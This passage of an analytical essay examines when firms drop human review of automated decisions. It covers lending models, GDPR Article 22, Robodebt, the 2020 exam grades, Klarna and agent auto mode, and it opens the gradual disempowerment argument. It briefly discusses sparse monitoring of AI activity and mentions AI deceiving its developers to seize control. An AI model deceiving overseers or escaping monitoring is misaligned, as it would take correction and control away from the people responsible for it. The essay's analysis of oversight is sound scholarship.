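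Part of the change therefore looks like a sensible move to a level where people can supervise better. It would be erosion if users also stopped watching, but neither of Anthropic's studies tests this. The test with dangerous commands measured how well people approve single steps. Neither study planted a harmful action in the middle of a long task to see whether an experienced user who was supposed to be monitoring would interrupt in time. The rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent is encouraging, but it does not show how many problems users missed.

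Software is also unusually easy to supervise in this way, because a programmer can run the finished code, test it and compare it with the old version before releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be slower or look different where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A lender that lets an agent approve loans cannot quickly test whether the approvals were sound, and it may have made thousands more loans by the time the first borrowers default.

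Auto mode also changes who sets the standard for risk. When users approved each action, they each decided what was too risky. Now Anthropic's classifier makes most of those decisions, and the company can change the standard for everyone with an update, much as Freddie Mac could by releasing a new version of Loan Prospector. Users keep formal override because they can add their own prohibitions or return to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service. Users of auto mode will come to those reviews with less practice at reading commands, although the testers' results suggest that clicking through routine requests gave them little practice anyway.

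## When competition forces firms to delegate

Lenders, unlike courts, compete, so a lender that keeps its underwriters may lose borrowers to a faster rival. According to the competitive lock-in argument, firms that keep human review lose to firms that drop it, until every firm must drop it or close.

Whether this is true of a particular firm depends on four amounts. Let V be what the firm gains each year from the mistakes its reviewers catch, P the extra that customers pay for human review, C the cost of the reviewers, and L the profit the firm loses because rivals without reviewers are faster or cheaper. Keeping review pays if

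V + P > C + L.

If V + P is less than C, even a monopolist would drop review. Competition forces a firm to drop it only when review is worth its cost but rivals' choices make L large enough to reverse the inequality, and the firm cannot absorb the loss. A firm with patient owners or captive customers could keep its reviewers for years.

### Adverse selection between lenders

A lender faces adverse selection when better-informed rivals turn away risky applicants, who then apply to it instead. Suppose there are two lenders and 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom would default. One lender uses credit scores to reject 70 of those 100, but it also rejects 90 people who would have repaid. The two lenders split the other 840 applicants evenly. The lender without scores accepts everyone, so it also lends to the 160 people the first lender rejected. Each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default costs $5,000.

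| | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lender, if neither scores | 500 | 50 | 10% | $200,000 |
| Lender with scores, if only one scores | 420 | 15 | 3.6% | $330,000 |
| Lender without scores, if only one scores | 580 | 85 | 14.7% | $70,000 |
| Each lender, if both use the same score | 420 | 15 | 3.6% | $330,000 |

A lender gains $130,000 by adopting the score if its rival does not use it, and $260,000 if its rival does. As in Arthur's model, abstaining costs more as others adopt. But these lenders are not locked in, because each earns more when both use the score than when neither does. The harm falls on the 90 applicants who would have repaid but can no longer borrow from anyone.

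The lender with scores can also start a price war. If it cuts its earnings on each good loan to $800 and its rival matches the cut, it still makes $249,000, while the rival loses $29,000.

The example assumes that rejected applicants try elsewhere. *The Winner's Curse in Banking* (1997) presented the first empirical evidence that they do, and that they worsen the pool for other banks. The example also assumes that the second lender cannot see who has already applied to the first. According to *Information disclosure and information acquisition in credit markets*, a better-informed lender's decision is a useful signal to its competitors. A lender that could see the 160 rejections could reject the same people and match its rival's results without paying for a score.

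The least realistic assumption is that a lender without scores accepts everyone. If its underwriters refused 50 of the 85 people who would default and 60 of the 495 who would repay, its default rate would fall to 7.4 per cent and its profit would rise to $260,000, before paying the underwriters. How badly a lender does without scores therefore depends on how good its underwriters are.

Lenders that buy a score still face competitive pressure. In the simulated loan market of *A simulation model for risk and pricing competition*, every lender suffers some adverse selection even when their scores are about equally good. Small gains in accuracy pay well, particularly when borrowers compare more offers. A lender with much better screening can also target its rivals' good customers. *Fintech lending and credit market competition* cites a 2019 study by Cornaggia and colleagues, which found that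 online lenders had taken profitable borrowers from established ones.

### What one car lender gained from scoring

In *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (2009), Einav, Jenkins and Levin measured what credit scoring was worth to a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. Until June 2001, the company did not look at applicants' credit histories and asked every buyer for at least $600 down. It then began scoring applicants with its own algorithm and asked the riskiest for as much as $1,500.

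Profit rose by roughly $1,000 per loan, on loans that averaged about $9,000. Fewer high-risk applicants bought a car, and those who did defaulted less often. Low-risk buyers got larger loans for better cars, at interest rates of nearly 30 per cent. The study compares one company before and after the change, so a shift in the local economy could explain part of the gain. The estimates held up, however, when Einav and colleagues adjusted for unemployment and house prices.

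A gain that large would put heavy pressure on any competitor that did not use credit scoring. Yet this company did not adopt scoring until twelve years after Fair, Isaac released its general-purpose score. Its executives traced the idea to hiring a senior manager with a quantitative background, and Einav and colleagues knew of no notable change in competition at the time.

The company also kept its salespeople and dealership managers, who still helped buyers choose a car and discussed the terms, but they had less say because headquarters now set the minimum down payment. The 2009 draft found little evidence that profits at different dealerships became more alike, but the published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, reports that they did and suggests that scoring may have replaced some of what local staff knew.

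### Using a model and removing the person

The lender without scores in the example could have caught up by buying scores while keeping every underwriter. This kind of adverse selection pushes lenders to use a model, but it gives them no reason to remove the underwriters.

Human review can be profitable for a lender that uses automated scores, but a rival's faster decisions can make it unprofitable. Suppose underwriters at one of the two scoring lenders reread its 420 approved files at $30 each, which costs $12,600. They refuse five people who would have defaulted and five who would have repaid, a net gain of $20,000 before the cost of review, so review adds $7,400 to profit. Then the rival drops its own review and starts answering in minutes, and 12 good borrowers go there because they do not want to wait. The first lender loses another $12,000, which raises the total cost of review to $24,600,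 and it does better to drop review too. Each lender would have been $7,400 better off if both had kept their reviewers.

This case meets every part of the claim, but only with these numbers. If three borrowers left instead of 12, the lender would keep human review. If the underwriters refused good and bad borrowers at random, review would not have been worth having. Nobody seems to have measured both how much reviewers improve on a score and how many customers a lender loses by making them wait.

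Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe another way that firms can give up human judgement and regret it. Two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, so the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the list. An independent evaluator might have spotted someone the algorithm underrated. The table gives invented figures for the average value of a firm's hire.

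| | Rival uses a human evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human evaluator | 85 | 83 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 92 | 84 |

Each firm gets a better hire with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore use it and get 84, although both would have got 85 with human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the humans and produces this outcome.

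The loss is probably small. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that even in the worst case, the best possible total is at most twice what firms achieve when each chooses for itself, provided that every source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than wrongly. In the invented example, the best total is 175, with one firm using each method, compared with 168 when both use the algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also concludes that the harm is modest when firms can choose freely, and points out that a single algorithm could combine information from several others. Because the loss comes from sharing one ranking, two firms with different algorithms could avoid much of it without employing human evaluators.

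### Review that pays only in a crisis

Some reviewers save more than they cost only when conditions change and the model fails. Suppose review costs a firm $10 million in a normal year. In a crisis, it saves the firm $60 million after paying for the reviewers, and saves other people $40 million. Each year has a one-in-ten chance of a crisis.

| | Expected saving per year | Expected cost per year | Decision |
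|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 0.1 × 60 = 6 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Drop review |
| Society | 0.1 × (60 + 40) = 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Keep review |

The firm would keep its reviewers if the chance of a crisis were above one in seven, and society would want it to if the chance were above one in eleven, so the two disagree only in the narrow range between. Few managers could estimate the chance well enough to know whether it was above either threshold, and a long period without a crisis would tempt them to underestimate it.

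This result arises because the firm bears only 60 per cent of the harm. Competition plays no part, since a firm without rivals would also compare 6 with 9. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, show in a general model that firms check too little whenever they bear less than the full cost of failure, and that checking vanishes as their share approaches zero. They add that one firm's checking produces tools and precedents that others can use for free. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds a similar gap for AI agents that can damage other companies. Investors allow for their own possible losses but take the probability of a shared loss as given.

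Competition can force a firm to drop worthwhile human review if the firm can't otherwise survive until a crisis comes. Suppose each year has a 10 per cent chance of a crisis. Review costs the firm $10 million in a quiet year and saves it a net $120 million in a crisis year, so on average it costs $9 million a year and saves $12 million. The firm's rivals have dropped review and cut their prices until they only break even in quiet years. If the firm matches those prices and keeps its reviewers, it loses $10 million in every quiet year. With reserves of $50 million, it runs out of money if the first five years are all quiet, and the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Investors who understood the bet might lend it more, but outsiders can't distinguish it from an overstaffed firm.

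The years before the subprime crisis offer some evidence that competition weakens screening in good times. Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, studied more than 50 million American mortgage applications from 2000 to 2006. They found that established subprime lenders refused fewer applicants where new lenders entered a local market, and concluded that the newcomers had "forced" them to. The newcomers could borrow at an average of 2.7 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for the established lenders.

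Across the mortgage market, however, established lenders refused more applicants when newcomers arrived, as they would if they feared receiving applicants whom other lenders had rejected. In the later version, Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012) also emphasize rising demand for credit. The study measured refusals and loan sizes, so it cannot show whether lenders cut back on staff or software, or simply became less cautious.

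In *Bank Competition, Information Choice and Inefficient Lending Booms*, Petriconi suggests why screening of any kind might suffer. A borrower can use an offer from a bank that has checked them carefully to bargain for a better one elsewhere. Banks check less because they can pay for a check and then lose the customer to a rival. In the model, banks lend too freely in good times and too little in recessions, and more competition makes both problems worse.

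Better software can also make attentive reviewers more expensive. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus whenever the final decision is correct, and checking a file properly costs the reviewer $1 of effort and catches half of the software's errors. If the software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 5 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $20 a file to make checking worthwhile. If the software is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, the bonus has to be at least $200. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), building on work by Bastani and Cachon, proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, this cost grows without limit as the software improves. An employer could avoid the problem by planting known errors and paying reviewers to find them.

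Firms can also review a sample, which costs less than a full review and is still safer than none. The sample may be tiny. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

### Lenders and customers that still rely on people

Competition does not quickly push every lender to remove human review. American car lenders' overall use of automation hardly changed between 2018 and 2022, and competition was one reason the Chinese small-business lender brought its loan officers back. These cases don't rule out a slower shift away from human review. No study seems to have followed mortgage lenders that underwrite by hand to see whether they earn less or go out of business sooner.

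Italian banks are a looser comparison. *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025) found that only 14 of 117 banks used AI to assess borrowers by the end of 2020. A year earlier, banks without it had lent €750 billion and banks with it €455 billion. But the technology was new, and a bank without AI may have used an ordinary credit score, so these banks had not necessarily kept human judgement.

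The study also covers relationship banking, in which a bank gets to know a business over many years. Companies with long relationships got worse terms in normal times, but more credit and lower interest rates during the pandemic. In effect, they paid in advance for help, which is one way to finance review that is useful only in a crisis. They also invested more and employed more people during the pandemic, so some of the benefit went to others. When the bank used AI scoring, both the extra cost and the protection were smaller. Gambacorta and colleagues did not test whether cheaper rivals lure these customers away in good years. If rivals do, the bank loses the income that pays for the protection.

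Dosis and Lashkarbolookie (2025) argue in *Collateral, Information and Welfare* that traditional lenders respond to better-informed competitors by offering loans backed by collateral. This may keep the traditional lenders in business, but it imposes costs and does not preserve their judgement of borrowers.

A niche can protect a firm for a time, as it did the used-car company. Einav and colleagues gathered from experts that a specialised credit score may be especially valuable in such a market, where a general score is worse at distinguishing people with temporary problems from persistently bad risks. The protection ended when the company built a model for that niche.

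Customers might also pay more for human judgement. Catalini and colleagues expect products with labels such as "human-approved" to sell at a higher price. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, found no such effect in an experimental market with 1,025 participants, who designed computer games with an AI agent's help or said what they would pay to play them. In the first of three studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games that an AI had designed alone and 37 cents for games that people had designed. Across the studies, telling buyers who had designed a game made no significant difference. They offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they weren't told and 6.0 cents more when they were.

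A game is a poor model for a decision about someone's home or job, because a player can tell within a minute whether a game is fun, while a refused applicant may want to explain themselves to a person. Even so, a firm would struggle to charge for good review, because customers cannot easily tell Carol's careful review from Dan's three-minute one. A rival could employ Dan, advertise human review and charge less.

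### What liability, rules and agreements can change

In the crisis example, the firm drops review because it ignores the $40 million that review would save other people. If the law made it pay for $30 million of that harm, review would save it an expected 0.1 × $90 million, or $9 million a year, and would break even. Full liability would make it worthwhile for the firm to keep the reviewers.

Liability works less well on a firm that cannot pay the full damages, a problem that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls judgment-proofness. A firm with assets of $70 million can lose no more than that in a crisis, whatever a court awards. It therefore still drops review, because its expected loss of at most $7 million a year is less than the $9 million it gains.

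Compulsory insurance would deal with this and with the problem of surviving until a crisis. An insurer that covered the whole $100 million would need about $10 million a year from a firm without reviewers, as much as the reviewers cost. In a quiet year, a firm that kept its reviewers would then be no worse off than its rivals. But the insurer would have to be able to tell whether a firm's review was effective, and would need enough capital to pay every client if the same crisis hit them all.

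A rule requiring every firm to keep human reviewers prevents firms from losing business to rivals that would otherwise drop theirs. But it also forces firms to keep reviewers who add nothing, and competitors outside the regulator's reach can still undercut those that comply. If the rule requires only that a person approve each decision, the cheapest way to comply is to hire someone who approves everything.

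Agreements between firms can fix only the harm that firms do to each other. The two lenders that each lost $7,400 by dropping review would both gain from a promise to keep it, though each could earn $4,600 more by breaking the promise while the other kept it. In the crisis example, an agreement would not help if the public bore the $40 million cost, because the firms would prefer to drop review together.

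*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agreements, but models a different kind of harm. In its model, a firm that replaces workers saves on wages, but those workers then buy less from every firm in the industry. With the paper's illustrative figures, replacing a worker who earned $100 saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. If ten firms share the market, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of that loss. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for all of them, and the excess grows with the number of firms. Voluntary agreements fail because each firm gains by automating, no matter what the others do. A tax of $31.50 per automated job would raise the automating firm's share of the cost to the full $35.

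That mechanism gives lenders little reason to keep underwriters, who make up a tiny share of any lender's borrowers. It matters more if firms across the economy replace staff at the same time.

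## Legal rights to human review and the withdrawal of automated systems

A lender that keeps human review may lose borrowers to rivals that drop it, but a law requiring all lenders to keep it would remove that disadvantage. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has included a rule of roughly this kind since it took effect in 2018. Organisations have also withdrawn automated systems without anyone invoking a right to human review, some after lawsuits or protests and others because they decided for themselves that the software worked badly.

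### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

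Suppose Ben applies online to a German bank and its software refuses him within seconds. If the bank relies on the contract exception, Ben can ask for an employee to reconsider and can explain his late payment. But if an employee signed off the refusal first, even after only three minutes with the file, the bank can argue that the decision was not "solely" automated and that Article 22 does not apply. European data protection authorities anticipated this argument in guidance they endorsed in 2018, which says that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. This comes close to requiring effective override, but a regulator would have to watch the clerks at work to know whether a bank had it.

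### When the score is the decision

Many lenders buy their scores from another company, which makes it harder to say who decided. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

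On SCHUFA's view, OQ could not have required a proper explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had not made the decision, and the lender might have owed her one but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court avoided this gap by treating the score itself as the decision. Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, which software alone had done. The effects were significant enough because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it binds companies even if no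 applicant invokes it.

Whether the ruling applies depends on how lenders use a score in practice rather than on what their rules allow. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to each of two banks, and staff at both banks may approve anyone. If one bank refuses 990 and the other refuses 600, the score plays a determining role at the first bank and a much weaker one at the second. The Court set no threshold, so a bank that refuses 800 could not be sure whether the ruling applied to it. Whether staff agreed with the score or merely deferred to it is irrelevant under the test, because the effect on applicants is the same.

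SCHUFA could escape the prohibition if lenders gave their staff more real discretion, which gives it an unusual legal incentive to favor effective human override. It could also seek an exception, but the Court left the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring was good enough to provide one.

### Explanations in Europe and reasons in America

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know how it was made. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient (Court of Justice of the EU, *Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025). The Court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the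 algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The Court said it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

In such an explanation, the company might tell Ben, who scored 290 on the fictional scorecard, that the cutoff was 300 and that he would have scored 370 without his late payment. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A national law cannot automatically exclude the right whenever a trade secret is involved.

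In the United States, by contrast, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B entitle a refused applicant to an explanation but not to human review. The lender must give its specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to request them, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Saying that the applicant fell short of the cutoff is not enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes one acceptable way to find the reasons behind a score. The lender compares the applicant's points for each characteristic with the average among people who scored at or just above the cutoff. Suppose those people averaged 110 points for late payments and 75 for their use of card limits, while Ben got 50 and 70. He was 60 points behind on late payments and 5 behind on card use, so the lender would name the late payment as a principal reason.

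Ben could use the notice to correct an error in his credit record or to improve his chances next year. But if he did pay late because he was in hospital, nobody has to consider his explanation. In that respect the American duty is weaker than Article 22, but it is harder to evade. It covers refusals by people as well as by software, so a lender can't avoid it by having a clerk sign them, and an applicant can easily tell whether the notice arrived.

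### The law at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act will add a duty of human oversight that applies whether or not a decision is solely automated. It classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias, and being able to disregard or reverse their output. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

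Lenders do not yet have to comply with the high-risk rules. These were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May to delay them (SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). The rules will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect in July, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus*.

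Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being "a prohibition with limited exceptions". The member states had similar concerns. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and does no more than clarify when a contract makes an automated decision "necessary".

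That clarification could matter a good deal because, on a strict reading of the present law, a bank whose underwriters could decide Ben's application would struggle to show that it needed software to decide alone. A June draft of the member states' position, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), rejects this reading. Under the draft, a bank may leave a decision to software even if a person could have made it, though Ben could still ask for human intervention afterwards.

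None of this is law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks cannot start until the Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, has agreed its own (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament's position in February 2027.

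The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened British law, moving it from restricting automated decisions in advance to guaranteeing human review afterwards for those who ask. It replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR and lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone without relying on one of the three old exceptions. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so approval by a clerk who approves everything should not count as involvement.

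### Green's objection to required oversight

These laws assume that a person can catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concludes that this assumption is mostly false. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that people cannot do what any of these policies ask. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, points out that reviewers often have many cases and little time.

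His second argument is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. An agency that wants to use a dubious algorithm can answer critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, even if the official's oversight does not improve the system. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before it starts.

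Two experiments provide some evidence against the first argument. Wang and colleagues found that reviewers improved on an algorithm's loan decisions, and Costello and colleagues found that suppliers with more discretion had fewer late payments. But those reviewers had useful information or explanations. The experiments show that oversight can work under good conditions, which is compatible with Green's demand that an agency prove it has created those conditions.

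A better reply is that much of Green's evidence about inattentive overseers applies less well to reviewing complaints than to checking every case. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applicants and is wrong about 200 of them. An employee who checks every refusal finds one mistake in 50 files and may soon stop looking. Now suppose the lender reviews refusals only on request, and that half of the 200 ask, along with 5 per cent of the other 9,800. The employee gets 590 files, of which 100, or about one in six, contain a mistake. The applicants also supply documents that the software never had.

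The right to request a review does not help the 100 wrongly refused applicants who never ask for one, and people with little money, time or confidence are probably overrepresented among them. It also does little to preserve alternatives to the software. At an hour each, 590 reviews would occupy one employee for about 15 weeks, so a lender could honour every request and still have nobody who could take over if it wanted to withdraw the system.

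### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Public bodies have nonetheless withdrawn many automated systems. *Automating Public Services* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, lists 61 that agencies had cancelled or paused in areas such as welfare, child protection, policing and immigration. The search covered Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States.

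The most common reason for cancelling a system was the agency's own doubt about whether it worked. Critical reporting, legal action and protests by civil society groups were also frequent causes, and many cancellations had more than one cause. Officials also cited concerns about privacy and discrimination.

The survey shows that public bodies sometimes reverse their delegation of decisions to automated systems. It cannot show how often, because Redden and colleagues looked for cancelled systems and did not count those still running. If an agency keeps its software because it has come to depend on it, that system would not appear among the 61. Cancellation can also mean replacing one system with another. The two best-known withdrawals happened in very different ways.

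### Robodebt

Australia pays many welfare benefits fortnightly and reduces them when recipients earn money. To find recipients who had under-reported their earnings, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings they reported with their annual income in tax records. Until 2015, its officers investigated the most suspicious mismatches by hand, about 20,000 a year, and could ask employers for payslips. The scheme later known as Robodebt automated most of this work, and at its peak in 2016 it started about 20,000 cases a week.

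The software's central method was to divide a person's annual income by 26 and assume that they had earned that amount every fortnight. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging would put their income at A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, when the true figure was zero.

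The department sent such people a letter asking them to confirm or correct the figures, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. Some of the letters went to old addresses. If people did not reply or could not find their payslips, the software could raise a debt without an officer examining the evidence. This moved the burden of proof from the department to people who were often poor or ill.

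Debtors could ask the department to review an automated debt decision and then appeal to a tribunal, and many who did so had their debts reduced or cancelled. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. An appeal by the department would have led to a more authoritative ruling, but it did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Each ruling therefore helped only one debtor, and the scheme continued. This strongly supports Green's view, because the right to human review existed, the reviewer was competent and correct, and the government could still point to the right of appeal as a safeguard.

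Government lawyers advised officials at the beginning, in 2014, that averaging did not comply with the law. Journalists and campaigners published stories of people with false debts from late 2016, and the national ombudsman criticised the scheme's fairness in 2017. But the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, and it defended the scheme.

The scheme was ended by a test case in the Federal Court, in which Deanna Amato challenged her debt with help from Victoria Legal Aid. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaging was unlawful. In November the department stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and days later the government conceded Amato's case. The scheme had run for more than four years. In May 2020 the government promised refunds. A class action later established that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7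 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$750 million of it. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

### England's examination grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school examinations in England because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Ofqual, the examinations regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have achieved and to rank the pupils within each grade. It expected the estimates to be too generous, so it built a statistical model to bring them into line with earlier years.

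For A-levels, the examinations that decide university places, the model calculated how many of each grade a school should receive in each subject. It started from the school's results in recent years and adjusted for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier examinations. It then assigned those grades in the order that teachers had ranked the pupils. If a school had 20 chemistry pupils and its teachers proposed six A grades, but the model allowed only three, the pupils ranked fourth, fifth and sixth would get a B however good their work had been. In large classes, the teachers' proposed grades had no influence. In very small classes, the model used them unchanged, which favoured private schools because they teach more small classes.

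Nobody reviewed individual results before Ofqual released them. Teachers supplied the ranking but could not alter the outcome, and pupils could not appeal against their teachers' judgement. A school could appeal if, for example, someone had used the wrong data or its past results were a poor guide to that year's class. Two days before the results, ministers promised that pupils could also appeal using their marks in practice examinations. Ofqual published rules for these appeals and withdrew them within hours.

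The results came out on 13 August, and 39 per cent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Pupils who had lost university places protested outside the Department for Education, and some prepared legal challenges. Scotland had abandoned a similar system on 11 August. On 17 August, the government and Ofqual gave every pupil the higher of the teachers' estimate and the model's grade.

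They could act that fast because Ofqual already had a human grade on file for each pupil and only had to release it. Nobody had to recruit examiners or reopen hundreds of thousands of cases.

The reversal does not prove that the teachers were more accurate than the model. Under the teachers' grades, about 38 per cent of A-level entries received an A or A*, compared with about 25 per cent in 2019, which is the inflation Ofqual had built its model to prevent. No pupil sat the examination, so neither set of grades can be checked against exam results, just as a lender cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The pupils rejected a method that could mark down an individual because of other people's results and gave that individual no realistic way to object.

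### Klarna's partial return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, faced competitors throughout. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month. According to Klarna, the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and cut the average time to resolve a query from 11 minutes to two. Most of the agents it displaced worked for outside contractors.

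In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Without an order from any court or regulator, Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely and on flexible hours so that customers could always reach a person.

The reversal was small, since the new programme started with a handful of people and the assistant kept most of the work. Later in 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than when it had announced the system. The company had restored human service for customers who wanted it, much as a legal right to human intervention would, but continued to automate the rest.

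### What made reversal possible

| | Robodebt | 2020 grades | Klarna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reversal | More than four years | Four days | About 15 months |
| Immediate cause | A court case the government could not win | Protests, with lawsuits in preparation | Managers' concern about quality |
| Who saw the harm | Debtors, one at a time | A whole year group on one morning | Individual customers |
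| Human alternative | Officers, but too few for the new caseload | Teachers' grades, already on file | Workers it could hire quickly |
| Competitors | None | None | Many |

Courts mattered most where the organisation had a reason to keep using its automated system. Robodebt brought in money, so complaints and lost appeals did not stop it. A ruling on one person's case, like those the tribunal made, would not have been enough, but a judgment about the method itself threatened every debt. The SCHUFA case resembles Amato's in this respect because it concerned how scoring works, not only whether one woman should have had a loan.

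Much of the difference in speed is due to how visible the victims were. The pupils could compare their grades with what their teachers had expected, and could see that thousands of others had the same complaint. A person who received a Robodebt letter might reasonably have thought that they had made a mistake years earlier. Refused borrowers are in a similar position, because each gets a separate decision and cannot see the creditworthy applicants whom the same model has rejected elsewhere.

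How much human decision-making each organisation could restore depended partly on how many people could still do the work. Australia's officers could have gone back to collecting payslips, but only for a small share of the cases the software had been opening, so withdrawing the software also meant pursuing far fewer debts. Ofqual's model had replaced examiners for a single summer, too short a time for anyone to lose a skill. Klarna could train a new agent fairly quickly, but a lender that had dismissed its underwriters ten years earlier would find it harder to replace them.

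Neither government had rivals that could win over its pensioners or pupils by staying automated. Klarna did have rivals and still found some human service worth paying for, which is evidence that competition can favour human service when customers notice poor quality. But customers can easily judge the quality of a chat, which they cannot do with a lender's review process. None of the three organisations had to give up a speed advantage while its competitors kept theirs, so these cases do not test the hardest form of lock-in.

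## The gradual disempowerment argument, premise by premise

Lock-in is hardest to escape when going back means giving up an advantage that an organisation's competitors keep. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, advanced AI could put companies, governments and the producers of culture in that position at the same time, until humanity could no longer change course. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper for a machine learning conference.

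The gradual disempowerment argument is that people could lose power to ordinary AI products if each improvement gave somebody a reason to replace a person. Most earlier warnings about AI taking power concerned a system that deceives its developers and then seizes control, which this argument does not require. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction from a careers advice organisation, describes how this might happen. A financial firm does well with AI traders, so its rivals copy it. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they do not understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. The AI follows instructions throughout, but it pursues measures of success that only roughly match what is good for people.

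The argument has five premises, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

1. AI becomes the more competitive choice for most roles, including management and government.
2. Organisations that keep people in those roles lose out to organisations that do not.
3. Institutions serve people partly because they need people, and will serve them less well when they no longer do.
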